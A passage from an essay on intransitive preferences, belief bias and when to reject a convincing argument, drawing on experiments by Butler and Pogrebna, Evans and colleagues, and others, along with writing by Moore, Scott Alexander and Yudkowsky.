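Perhaps researchers rarely found cycles because they rarely offered the right options. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a paradox that the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła published in 1959. One of their sets of three gambles illustrates it. Each prize in a row is equally likely:

| Gamble | Prizes |
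|---|---|
| X | £15, £15 or £3 |
| Y | £10 for certain |
| Z | £27, £5 or £5 |

X pays more than Y two times in three, and Y pays more than Z two times in three. Yet Z pays more than X five times in nine, because Z pays more whenever it pays £27 and also when it pays £5 and X pays £3. If a fund manager rewarded brokers for beating one particular rival, they would have good reason to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. These choices are not irrational, but the brokers are choosing "X against Y" or "X against Z", which are different prospects, rather than X itself.

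The researchers gave ten such sets and a control set to 100 students at the University of Warwick. The students chose one gamble from each pair in two rounds and played one of their choices for money. With the gambles above, 59 of the 100 students chose in a circle in the first round and 60 in the second. On average over the ten sets, about 26 per cent chose in a circle, against 6 per cent for the control set.

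Switching between transitive orders can't explain a figure like 59 per cent. Someone who draws afresh from ABC, BCA and CAB for each choice completes the circle (2/3)³ = 8/27 of the time, or about 30 per cent, and no other mixture of orders does so more often. Mistakes can't easily explain it either. Someone with one fixed order who errs less than half the time on each pair will choose in a circle less than half the time, and will come near half only by choosing almost at random on one pair and practically never erring on the other two. There is also evidence against noise in the students' consistency, since the 51 who changed their answers least between rounds averaged 6.2 circles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6.

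Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank each set of three, which bears on Tullock's objection. The students could do so, but their rankings often contradicted their choices between pairs. They chose Y 35.5 per cent of the time when Z was the only alternative, but put Y first 48.5 per cent of the time when X was also available. Switching between fixed orders of preference could not produce this increase, because every order that puts Y first also puts Y above Z. The students chose Z in 129 of the 200 choices between Y and Z, and in 97 of those cases they then ranked Y above Z. They seem to have judged each gamble partly by the other gambles on offer.

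I find this the most convincing laboratory evidence of cycles, although it comes from carefully chosen gambles. The set in the table produced by far the most cycles of the ten, and it had already stood out in a pilot study, where 19 of 27 people chose in cycles. In another set, the researchers swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z and raised Z's top prize to £30, and the number of cycles fell from 119 in 200 to 42.

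Most of the students also cycled in the opposite direction from the paradox, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Each time, they chose the gamble less likely to pay more. Butler and Pogrebna had half expected this, because their gambles resembled those that produce preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Still, the paradox helped them find the cycles but did not explain them. Michael Birnbaum, who had also criticised the test of Regenwetter and colleagues, reanalysed the data in 2020 with a model that allows for errors. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, he still found significant violations of transitivity, but they did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation.

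### What response times add

The economist Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the speed of people's choices to separate preference from noise. Suppose someone picks A over B 14 times in 20. She might still like B more on average, if lopsided noise often pushes A slightly ahead. But then A would tend to win narrowly and B by wide margins, and people decide faster when the margin is wide, so her quick choices would favour B. The researchers therefore check every possible cut-off time. If she chose A at least as often as B within one second, within two seconds and so on, then she cannot prefer B on average, as long as the noise averages out to zero. When every comparison in a circle passes this check, they attribute the circle to her preferences rather than to noise.

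Researchers using this method would not wrongly conclude that the supervisor's preferences are circular. On two days of the week A is a little nearer than B, but on Wednesdays B is next door and A is the farthest of the three. If she answers fastest when the difference is greatest, her fastest answers favour B, and the researchers would draw no conclusion about A and B.

They applied the method to two existing experiments. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. For most people the method could settle only some of the possible circles of three or more gambles, on average 21 per cent in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. Of the circles it settled, 19 per cent violated transitivity in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second.

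The most common violations in the first experiment involved Tversky's own gambles, with the prizes adjusted to modern prices. In one of them, people twice gave up $1.27 of prize money for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then gave up a 2/24 chance to get the $2.54 back. This circle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the method could settle all three comparisons. Tversky had predicted the opposite circle, in which people choose the larger prize when the gambles differ slightly and the better chance when they differ a lot. Several common circles in the scanner study do run in the direction he predicted. People apparently accept a rate of exchange between prize and chance in small trades that they reject in a large one, but whether the small trades favor the prize or the chance varies.

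The main assumption is that speed reflects strength of preference in the same way for both options. That could fail if, for example, someone habitually picks the larger prize quickly but takes longer to pick the better chance of winning. Her fast choices would then favour the gamble with the larger prize even if she didn't prefer it.

### Inconsistency or indifference

A person who takes A today and B tomorrow may not mind which she gets. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, studied this possibility with 308 people in Bonn and St Andrews. Each person saw 15 menus of two to four gambles, five times each, without learning any outcomes in between. They could also put off a choice, for a fee of 50 cents or pence if that menu was later picked for payment. The researchers merged each person's five answers to a menu,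 so someone who sometimes took A and sometimes B counted as indifferent between them.

After merging, nobody had a strict cycle, in which a person always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions consistently with a single ranking, more than half of them only because the researchers allowed for indifference. About half of the participants still broke transitivity in a weaker way, for instance by always choosing A over C despite being indifferent between A and B and between B and C.

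People also became more consistent with practice. The share who violated transitivity within a single round fell from 25 per cent in the first round to 12 per cent in the fifth. Since nobody had learnt anything new about the gambles, some early violations probably came from unfamiliarity.

The absence of strict cycles is weaker evidence against circular preferences than it seems. A single departure in five rounds means that a strict preference counts as indifference, so a strict cycle requires all 15 choices to fit the pattern. Someone with circular preferences who followed them 90 per cent of the time would show a strict cycle only about a fifth of the time (0.9^15 is about 0.21). The researchers also had not designed their gambles to produce cycles, and in two of the nine pairs one gamble was plainly better than the other. Their results are therefore compatible with those from Warwick and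 Zurich. Cycles seem to be uncommon among ordinary gambles and common among a few specially designed ones, and practice reduces them.

### Dropping the weaker evidence

If some cycles are real, they may come from a way of choosing that usually works well. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied choices in which evidence about the options arrives bit by bit. They report that people use "selective integration", discarding information at each moment about whichever option is doing worse.

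An invented example shows how this produces a cycle. Three options receive scores at three moments:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Someone who adds up all the scores finds the options equal. But if she compares A with B and counts only the higher score at each moment, A's total is 3 + 2 = 5 and B's is 3, so she prefers A. In the same way, she prefers B to C and C to A, each time by 5 to 3. This circle has the same structure as the choice of flats, with moments in place of rent, size and location. Discarding only part of the lower score produces the same circle with smaller margins. In their fourth experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues gave people options of equal value that formed this kind of circle, and found significant violations of transitivity.

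Selective integration helps because of late noise, which disturbs a decision after the senses have taken in the information, for instance while the brain keeps running totals. Suppose A scores 3, 3 and 1 while B scores 2, 2 and 2. The full totals are 7 and 6, and a small disturbance could reverse their order. With selective integration the totals are 6 and 2, and a disturbance of the same size is much less likely to reverse it.

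The method sometimes picks the wrong option. If A scores 7, 4 and 4 while B scores 1, 6 and 6, then A is better by 15 to 13, but someone who drops the lower score in each pair prefers B by 12 to 7. Whether the method helps overall depends on how noisy the person's later processing is. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, which is consistent with their having adapted to the noise, though a correlation can't prove it. But the work shows how a person who makes cyclic choices might end up with more reward than she would by trying to weigh everything with the same noisy brain.

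The explanation applies best to quick decisions based on a stream of evidence. May's students had plenty of time and all the information about both candidates in front of them, so noise is less of a reason for them to count attributes.

### Better theories and majority verdicts

Beliefs can run in a circle for the same reason as preferences. Scientists compare theories by several standards, and Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Suppose a scientist uses three of them and, as with the flats, each theory ranks first on one standard, second on another and third on the last. Theory A ranks first on accuracy, second on simplicity and third on scope. Theory B ranks second, third and first on the same standards, and theory C ranks third, first and second. If she calls a theory better when it wins on most standards, then A is better than B, B is better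 than C, and C is better than A. The philosopher Peter Baumann argued in 2005 that "is a better theory than" is therefore not a transitive relation.

Giving each theory a single score would avoid the circle, but it requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a gain in simplicity, and Kuhn thought that reasonable scientists could disagree about that. A cleverer way of combining the rankings won't help either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, always return a ranking, agree with the standards whenever they are unanimous, judge each pair only by how the standards rank that pair, and avoid letting one standard decide everything. Arrow was writing about voters, and Samir Okasha applied his theorem to the choice between scientific theories in 2011.

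Baumann's point does not apply to probability. If "better" means "more probable on the evidence", each theory has a single probability, so no cycle can arise. A scientist whose comparisons run in a circle can still ask which theory is most likely to be true. But cycles can arise again when she asks which theory to work on, since scope and fruitfulness also matter for that choice.

The discursive dilemma extends the problem from comparisons to beliefs in general. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

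| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The defendant loses if the court votes on the two issues and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes directly on the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent verdicts on P, Q and their conjunction if it accepts any consistent opinions, treats all judges alike and treats all propositions alike.

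The flats are an example of this dilemma. Let the three judges be rent, size and location, let P be "A is better than B", and let Q be "B is better than C". Rent supports both claims, size supports only P, and location supports only Q. The last column then also shows which standards rank A above C, and only rent does.

A single mind can reach the same verdicts if it moves between three states, as the supervisor moved between classrooms, and believes whatever it accepts most of the time. It accepts P two thirds of the time, Q two thirds of the time, and both together one third of the time. One third is the lowest figure Adams's bound allows, because P and Q each have an uncertainty of one third, and the uncertainty of their conjunction can be at most the sum of the two. This is a small version of the preface paradox, with two claims and a threshold of one half for belief.

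Singer's reader could be in this position. Suppose she has five equally common moods. In each of four moods she doubts a different one of his four premises, and in the fifth she accepts them all. She then accepts each premise four times in five. But if she accepts his conclusion only when she accepts all the premises, she will reject it four times in five, even though her views are consistent at every moment.

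## Judging an argument by its conclusion

Some readers judge an argument by looking first at its conclusion. Singer's reader finds no faulty step but is still sure there must be one, and that certainty can come only from the conclusion. Psychologists have studied a simpler form of this habit, called belief bias, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises partly by whether they already believe it.

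### Good arguments rejected and bad ones accepted

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, popularised the design that most later researchers have used. They wrote syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. Some conclusions followed and some did not, and half of each kind were believable. One set of four ran as follows, with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

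| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

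The argument at the bottom left is the most tempting of the four. Its conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic judged one argument of each kind, each on a different topic and each buried in a short passage like a news article. The instructions told them to assume that the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. The percentages who said "yes" were:

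| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students were right 92 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27 per cent when they conflicted. In the second experiment, a group who saw only the premises also showed the bias, so it did not depend on the long passages. The bias persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed twice that students should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically.

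Some of the students thought aloud as they worked. They never mentioned the premises on about four problems in ten, and they reasoned forwards from the premises to the conclusion on only about a quarter. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion wrongly rejected the argument 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who reasoned forwards. But even those who reasoned forwards accepted 54 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

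In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their response to one was almost no guide to their response to the other. Of the 16 who accepted one of these arguments, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. The students therefore did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people.

### Whether belief changes the reasoning

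In the first experiment, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, and equally often when it was believable. Later psychologists mostly took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Evans and colleagues found little support in what the students said aloud for the idea that people check an argument only when they disbelieve its conclusion. Students who started from the conclusion went on to the premises only slightly more often when they found it unbelievable. The researchers thought it more likely that students felt free to accept a conclusion they believed as long as the premises did not contradict it. Another possibility was that belief had a stronger effect when the conclusion was believable, since the believable conclusions scored near the top of a seven-point believability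 scale and the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that people might reason equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions. They used signal detection theory, a model of how people sort things that are hard to tell apart. Suppose that each argument gives a person an impression of strength, and that she says "valid" when the impression passes a certain level. Suppose also that the impressions for valid and invalid arguments follow overlapping bell curves, with the average valid argument one standard deviation stronger than the average invalid one. If her standard is strict, she might accept 50 per cent of valid arguments and 16 per cent of invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. If it is lenient, she might accept 98 per cent and 84 per cent, a gap of only 14. She tells the two kinds apart equally well in both cases, but the gap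 shrinks because she accepts most arguments of either kind. So if people are more lenient towards believable conclusions, they will seem to reason worse about them even if they reason just as well.

One can allow for this by converting each acceptance rate into a position on the bell curve and taking the difference between valid and invalid arguments. Doing this with the pooled figures from 1983 reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the second experiment, the difference is 1.43 standard deviations when the conclusions are unbelievable and 0.67 when they are believable. In the third, the differences are 1.63 and 0.90. However, each student gave only one or two answers of each kind, and pooling different people's answers can distort the result.

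*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with a model that allowed for differences between people and between arguments. The 993 participants rated how sure they were that each argument was valid or invalid on a six-point scale. They told valid from invalid about equally well whether the conclusion was unbelievable (a separation of 0.67) or believable (0.62). The data made a difference very close to zero between these two conditions about seven times as probable as before.

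Such an average could hide effects that cancel out. Trippas and colleagues suggest that an unbelievable conclusion may prompt some people to look for counterexamples while making the argument harder for others to follow. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2013 study by Trippas and others found that belief did affect accuracy under some conditions, such as when able people had unlimited time to evaluate complex syllogisms.

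The model also leaves open how belief affects people who tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion. They may demand less of an argument when they like its conclusion, or a believable conclusion may make every argument for it seem stronger by the same amount. Both possibilities produce the same answers in the usual experiment. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) defends the first with a more elaborate version of the model. On either account, a believable conclusion makes people more likely to accept bad arguments as well as good ones, so even if belief changes only their willingness to say "valid", that is no reason to trust their judgement of arguments they welcome.

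### Moore's reversal

The Plymouth students had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. But a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, in this case "no addictive things are cheap". So a student who disbelieved the conclusion had a good reason to reject the argument as a guide to the truth, though not to call it invalid.

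The philosopher G. E. Moore used this kind of reason against sceptics who argued that nobody can know that an external world exists. He held up a hand and was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise in an argument that he could not know it. The sceptic reasons by modus ponens, from the premises to the conclusion, while Moore reasoned by modus tollens, from the conclusion being false to a premise being false. Both patterns are valid, so logic does not settle which to use. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an online essay named after a philosophers' saying about this reversal, collects many disputes in which each side uses a different pattern.

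Under Moore's reversal, a reader who is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true should deny a premise. The comparison should be with all the premises together. If a reader gives each of Singer's four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent (0.9^4). If she is 75 per cent sure that his conclusion is false, she is surer of that than of all four premises together, although she is surer still of each premise by itself.

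Probability theory can replace the choice with a compromise. Suppose this reader initially gives the conclusion a probability of 0.1 and treats it as independent of the premises. She then learns that the premises entail it. This rules out the case in which all four premises are true and the conclusion is false, which had a probability of 0.656 × 0.9 = 0.590. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.410, so the conclusion's new probability is 0.1/0.410, or about 0.24. The probability of each premise falls from 0.9 to (0.9 − 0.590)/0.410, or about 0.76. She still thinks the conclusion is probably false, but she considers it more than twice as likely as before and trusts every premise less.

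A reader who starts with the same confidence in the premises but gives the conclusion an even chance ends up 74 per cent sure of it. Both readers have responded correctly to the same argument. They still disagree because they started with different views of the conclusion, and repeating the argument will not resolve that.

The main danger of the reversal is that anyone can use it to protect any belief. *One Man's Modus Ponens* cites the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian's faith in the resurrection to the memory of someone falsely accused of a crime. The accused may keep believing in his innocence, however strong the public evidence against him, because he remembers what he did. His memory counts as evidence because he would probably remember things differently if he were guilty. The comparison works only if faith depends on the truth in a similar way, which a critic of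 Plantinga would dispute. A strong feeling that a conclusion is false justifies the reversal only to the extent that the feeling would probably be absent if the conclusion were true.

The reversal also does not identify a mistake in the original argument. Gary Drescher, whom the essay quotes, distinguishes countering an argument (arguing for the opposite conclusion) from invalidating it (finding the false premise or bad step). Moore countered the sceptics without invalidating their argument. Two people who only counter each other can argue indefinitely, since each has a reason to think the other is wrong but neither has found the mistake.

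### Which belief people give up

Once people accept that a conclusion is false, they still have to decide which premise to reject. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments on this choice, with 62, 60 and 60 participants. A typical problem gave a rule (people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate) and a fact (Alice was worried), then added that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. Giving up either the rule or the fact would have restored consistency.

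In the first experiment, participants explained the conflict in their own words. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 83 per cent implied a change to the rule and 17 per cent a change to the fact. Participants said, for example, that someone with good ways of coping can concentrate despite worry. They seldom said that Alice was not worried. In the second experiment, the researchers supplied such an explanation and called its source trustworthy, and 86 per cent of the answers changed the rule or made some other broad revision.

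The third experiment replaced each general rule with several specific ones. One problem had four rules, one for each pairing of a drink (orange juice or cola) with a person (Tom or Sarah). Under each rule, the drink gives that person energy if it contains sugar. Participants learnt that the orange juice did not give Tom energy, and that a sugary drink might not give energy to someone with a metabolic disorder. Changing one belief was enough to remove the contradiction, but participants changed an average of 2.14 in problems of this type. In 67 per cent of answers across all the problems, they changed more beliefs than consistency required.

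Vasileiou and colleagues present this as a preference for revisions that are larger than necessary. I think the extra changes were often sensible. If a metabolic disorder explains why orange juice does nothing for Tom, then cola will probably do nothing for him either, and correcting only the rule about orange juice would fix one failure without removing its cause.

We can learn less from the experiments about arguments like Singer's, because participants had to treat the surprising fact as true and never had to weigh it against the premises. The explanations in the second and third experiments also pointed to the rules, which were everyday generalisations with obvious exceptions, like "birds fly". Still, people who reject Singer's conclusion probably behave similarly. They are unlikely to doubt that famine is bad or that relief funds can help, and more likely to look for an exception to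 his general principle.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Moore could at least reply by pointing to a hand. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, defends people who refuse to accept an argument when they have no such reply and can find nothing wrong with it. His essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019) describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky. The book convinced him completely. The rebuttals then convinced him that it was absurd, the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again that it was right, and this went on for several more rounds.

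He escaped by reading other cranks. Some of them argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these arguments had to be wrong, yet all of them had seemed nearly proven, so he concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and declines to be persuaded otherwise.

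Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. Suppose someone gives a strange claim a probability of 1 per cent, and would meet a flawless-seeming argument for it with probability 0.9 if it were true. Write f for the probability of meeting such an argument if the claim were false. After meeting one, she should give the claim a probability of

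0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f)

The result depends heavily on f:

| Chance of a flawless-seeming argument if the claim is false (f) | Probability of the claim after meeting one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 48% |

Two people can therefore start with the same opinion, hear the same argument, find no fault in it and still rightly end up with very different beliefs. A historian who would spot the flaw in 99 of 100 bad arguments should take the claim seriously, while a layman who would spot it in only 70 should barely change his mind.

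A convincing argument is also weaker evidence when it has been selected from many attempts. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and only one false argument in 100 would fool her. If 100 people have independently tried to argue for the claim, and she hears the attempt that sounds best, the chance that at least one sounds flawless even though the claim is false is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. Even if a true claim were certain to produce a flawless-seeming argument, hearing one would raise the claim's probability only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. People reading a bestselling book of pseudohistory or listening to a practised salesman are usually in this position.

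Alexander thinks most people are usually right to refuse to follow arguments to strange conclusions. Otherwise any politician, swindler or charming partner could talk them into anything. He gives the respectable example of doctors, who ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until others have repeated and reviewed them.

But he goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a new theory of the Bronze Age was right. His reasoning supports keeping his earlier opinion, which need not have been certain. It also assumes that false arguments are exactly as convincing as true ones. When f is 0.3, a single argument changes the probability of the claim only a little, but five independent arguments of that quality would raise it from 1 per cent to about 71 per cent. Someone who dismissed each of them as worthless would stay at 1 per cent.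 In practice, five arguments by one enthusiast are rarely independent, so his habit does less harm when the arguments come from a crank than when the evidence comes from several fields.

### Why the steps still need checking

In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018), Yudkowsky defends a stricter rule, that people should judge each step of an argument regardless of whether they like the conclusion. Otherwise they will accept bad arguments whenever they already agree with it. He imagines someone who accepts the scientific consensus on global warming and hears a friend cite one scorching day last summer as evidence for it. A partisan might say the day counts because it belonged to a long run of record temperatures. A fairer person notices that she would laugh at anyone who cited one very cold day as evidence against global warming, so she rejects her friend's argument too.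 Yudkowsky says he would pay at least 5 per cent more for a used car from the fairer person.

The Plymouth experiments suggest that he is worried about the right mistake. Students caught nearly all the invalid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved, but accepted between 66 and 92 per cent of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. A habit of rejecting strange conclusions does not prevent these errors, because it never makes anyone suspicious of arguments for familiar ones. Suppose a reader sees ten arguments for a claim she likes and ten against it, and half of each set are bad. If she finds the faults only in the unwelcome arguments, she is left with ten for the claim and five against, and will feel that she has examined the question carefully.

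Judging steps separately can also lead people to truths that they would otherwise reject. Many mathematical results seem wrong at first, and somebody who trusted her first impression over the proof would never learn them. Yudkowsky allows that a good ordinary argument can have a false conclusion, though he thinks this is rare. His example is Lord Kelvin, who argued carefully along several lines that the Earth was less than 100 million years old. All of these arguments failed because nobody in his day knew about nuclear reactions. Someone with strong independent evidence of an older Earth would have been right to doubt Kelvin's premises before anyone could say what they left out.

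This case shows that Yudkowsky's rule and Moore's reversal are compatible, because the rule concerns whether a step is sound and the reversal concerns whether the premises are true. A reader can accept that Kelvin's conclusion, or Singer's, follows from its premises and still not believe it, provided she accepts that she is doubting a premise. She goes wrong if she calls the argument invalid or a proof depending on whether she likes its conclusion.

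It is harder to judge an argument's steps separately from its conclusion when the steps are too many or too technical for the reader to check reliably, a problem that Hume raised about long proofs. If a page of algebra ends with 1 = 2, readers know that it contains a mistake before they find the line that divides by zero. The conclusion is good evidence that some step is bad, but it is only a reason to look for that step and does not show which one it is. A fair reader would look just as hard for mistakes in a page of algebra that reached the conclusion she hoped for.

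### What someone who refuses still owes

A reader can reasonably refuse a conclusion if she has independent reasons to doubt it that outweigh the premises taken together. She can also reasonably refuse it if she knows that bad arguments on the subject regularly fool her. Alexander's attitude to the Bronze Age meets both conditions, since archaeologists give him independent reasons for doubt and his record with Velikovsky shows how easily he is fooled. The second condition matters less for a short argument in plain words. Singer's reader can hardly claim that five lines about clothes and famine are too technical for her, so she needs independent reasons to doubt the conclusion.

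Someone who rejects an argument's conclusion, even reasonably, must also become less confident in the argument's premises or steps. If the argument is valid, by Adams's bound her doubts about the premises must add up to at least her confidence that the conclusion is false. She does not have to know which premise is wrong, but she can't go on believing all of them as firmly as before. If she instead blames a step in the reasoning, she must be less sure of that step.

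Unidentified doubt does not have to fall equally on every premise. Suppose a reader of Singer is nearly certain that famine is bad and that donations can prevent some of it, but less sure of his moral claims. As before, she begins by treating all the claims as independent, then learns that the premises entail the conclusion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suffering and death from hunger are very bad | 99% | 97% |
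| 2. People ought to prevent such things when the sacrifice is not morally significant | 80% | 45% |
| 3. Donations can prevent some of this suffering | 99% | 97% |
| 4. Some of what people buy instead has no moral significance | 90% | 73% |
| 5. They ought to give that money away | 10% | 27% |

She has found no mistake in the principle on line 2, but her confidence in it falls the most because she was least sure of it. She must then apply that lower confidence to other cases. If she later condemns a government for letting people die when it could have saved them cheaply, she can't base her criticism on a principle she now thinks is probably false. She may find a narrower principle that applies to the government but not to her own spending, and stating it would turn her vague doubt into an objection that other people could test.

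People who refuse arguments because they lack expertise also depend on others who do not refuse them. Alexander concedes that people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, or followers of Velikovsky. But he adds that they are "the only people who can figure out if something basic and unquestionable is wrong". His trust in archaeologists makes sense only if some of them follow arguments against their own consensus and would say so if one succeeded. When archaeologists change their minds, a layman who refused the argument because he could not judge it no longer has that reason to refuse.

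## The argument that intelligence raises the cost of inconsistency

People who reject arguments they cannot fault are protecting themselves against cleverer talkers. One hypothesis about the evolution of the mind describes this habit as a makeshift defence that people needed because their beliefs and preferences were never consistent.

According to the hypothesis, the ancestors of modern humans had little use for a consistent picture of the world. Their beliefs about prey had to work on the hunt and their beliefs about neighbours at home, and a contradiction between the two did no harm if nothing brought them together. As intelligence grew, people began to carry conclusions from one part of their thinking into another, and contradictions began to cause harm. Making the whole mind consistent would have been difficult, so evolution added kludges, local repairs that stop one failure without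 removing its cause.

A dislike of being exploited could be one of these repairs. Someone who notices that a series of trades is leading her in a circle resents it and stops. Many people also feel uneasy when asked to bet on their opinions or put numbers on them, and this makes conflicts between the opinions harder to exploit. But both habits have other explanations, such as a dislike of risk, and the hypothesis remains speculative. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

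1. Conflicting beliefs or preferences cost little while a mind uses them in separate situations.
2. A more intelligent mind brings them together more often, and so do more intelligent rivals.
3. When they meet, the conflict costs something.
4. Intelligence does not lower this cost in other ways by as much as it raises it.
5. So the cost of inconsistency grows with intelligence.

The fourth line usually goes unstated and is the easiest to doubt, because a clever person may be harder to exploit even if her preferences are just as inconsistent. If the separate claim about kludges is right, people will be good at avoiding exploitation while remaining inconsistent.

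A popular tale seems to support the first line, but its likely source is unreliable. In the tale, traders in societies without mathematics would swap one thing for another twice in a row but refuse to swap two for two. It probably goes back to the Victorian traveller Francis Galton, who claimed in 1853 that a Damara herdsman in southern Africa would sell a sheep for two sticks of tobacco, and then a second sheep for two more, but became confused when offered four sticks for both. This is a colonial traveller's story about people he looked down on, so it is not reliable evidence of how they reasoned. Even if the sale happened as he described, a seller who distrusts a stranger has good reason to finish one deal before starting the next.

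### When a contradiction is worth removing

Removing a contradiction pays when

f × s > c

where f is the number of times a year that the contradiction causes a loss, s is the average size of the loss, and c is the yearly cost of finding and removing it. Suppose a circle in someone's tastes costs her £2 once every five years. She loses 40p a year, which would hardly justify an hour of self-examination. A trading firm with the same circle in its prices might meet someone ready to exploit it a hundred times a day.

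*Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2016 blog post, compares worrying about being exploited through circular preferences to never going outside for fear of attack. It argues that most people who ask about somebody's preferences are neutral or want to help. The post makes an exception for investors, who should probably remove circles from their preferences as they notice them.

Intelligence can raise f even for someone who never meets a swindler, because it allows longer plans that rely on more beliefs. A plan that relies on two beliefs has only one pair that could conflict, while a plan that relies on ten has 45. Longer plans also tend to have more at stake, so s rises too. Cleverer rivals raise f further by finding openings that others would miss, but a cleverer victim is also quicker to notice the attempt. If everyone becomes more intelligent together, these two effects may cancel out, and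 the people in most danger are those whose rivals are much cleverer than they are.

Some contradictions do the most harm when a person doesn't consider their parts together. For example, a man might have £1,000 in savings at 2 per cent interest and owe £1,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent. He loses £180 a year without anyone tricking him, and he keeps losing it until he thinks about the two accounts together. This counts against the first line of the argument, because intelligence doesn't increase his loss. But it also gives a more intelligent mind another reason to become consistent, because intelligence lets him see that he can avoid the loss.

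The effort of checking, c, may rise as well. A more intelligent person compares two beliefs faster but probably has more beliefs to compare. A hundred beliefs form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so someone with ten times as many beliefs who checks each pair ten times as fast still needs about ten times as long to check them all. Checking pairs would also miss any conflict that appears only when three beliefs are considered together, and a thousand beliefs form about 166 million groups of three.

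### Three trades and a loss

The money pump is the standard illustration of how inconsistency could cost someone money. Suppose a woman owns painting C. She prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A, and each preference is strong enough that she would pay £1 to swap. A dealer who owns A and B makes her three offers:

| Offer | She gives | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and £1 | B | £1 |
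| 2 | B and £1 | A | £2 |
| 3 | A and £1 | C | £3 |

She ends up with the painting she started with and £3 less. If nothing about her changes, the dealer can begin again, and a hundred rounds would cost her £300.

The argument assumes that she would swap a painting she owns for any painting she would choose over it in a shop. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* points out that people are often more reluctant to give up what they have, and that this can be reasonable, since they already know how to live with it. If each of her preferences is worth £1 to her, but she would swap only for a painting worth at least £2 more, the dealer sells her nothing. Her choices between pairs of paintings she doesn't own could still run in a circle.

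Her preferences may also change between offers. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes a man at a conference who takes a steak on his first visit to the buffet, a salad on his second and sliced peaches on his third. His choices look inconsistent only if we forget what he has already eaten. Veit argues that we should judge his strategy over the whole meal, not each choice by itself.

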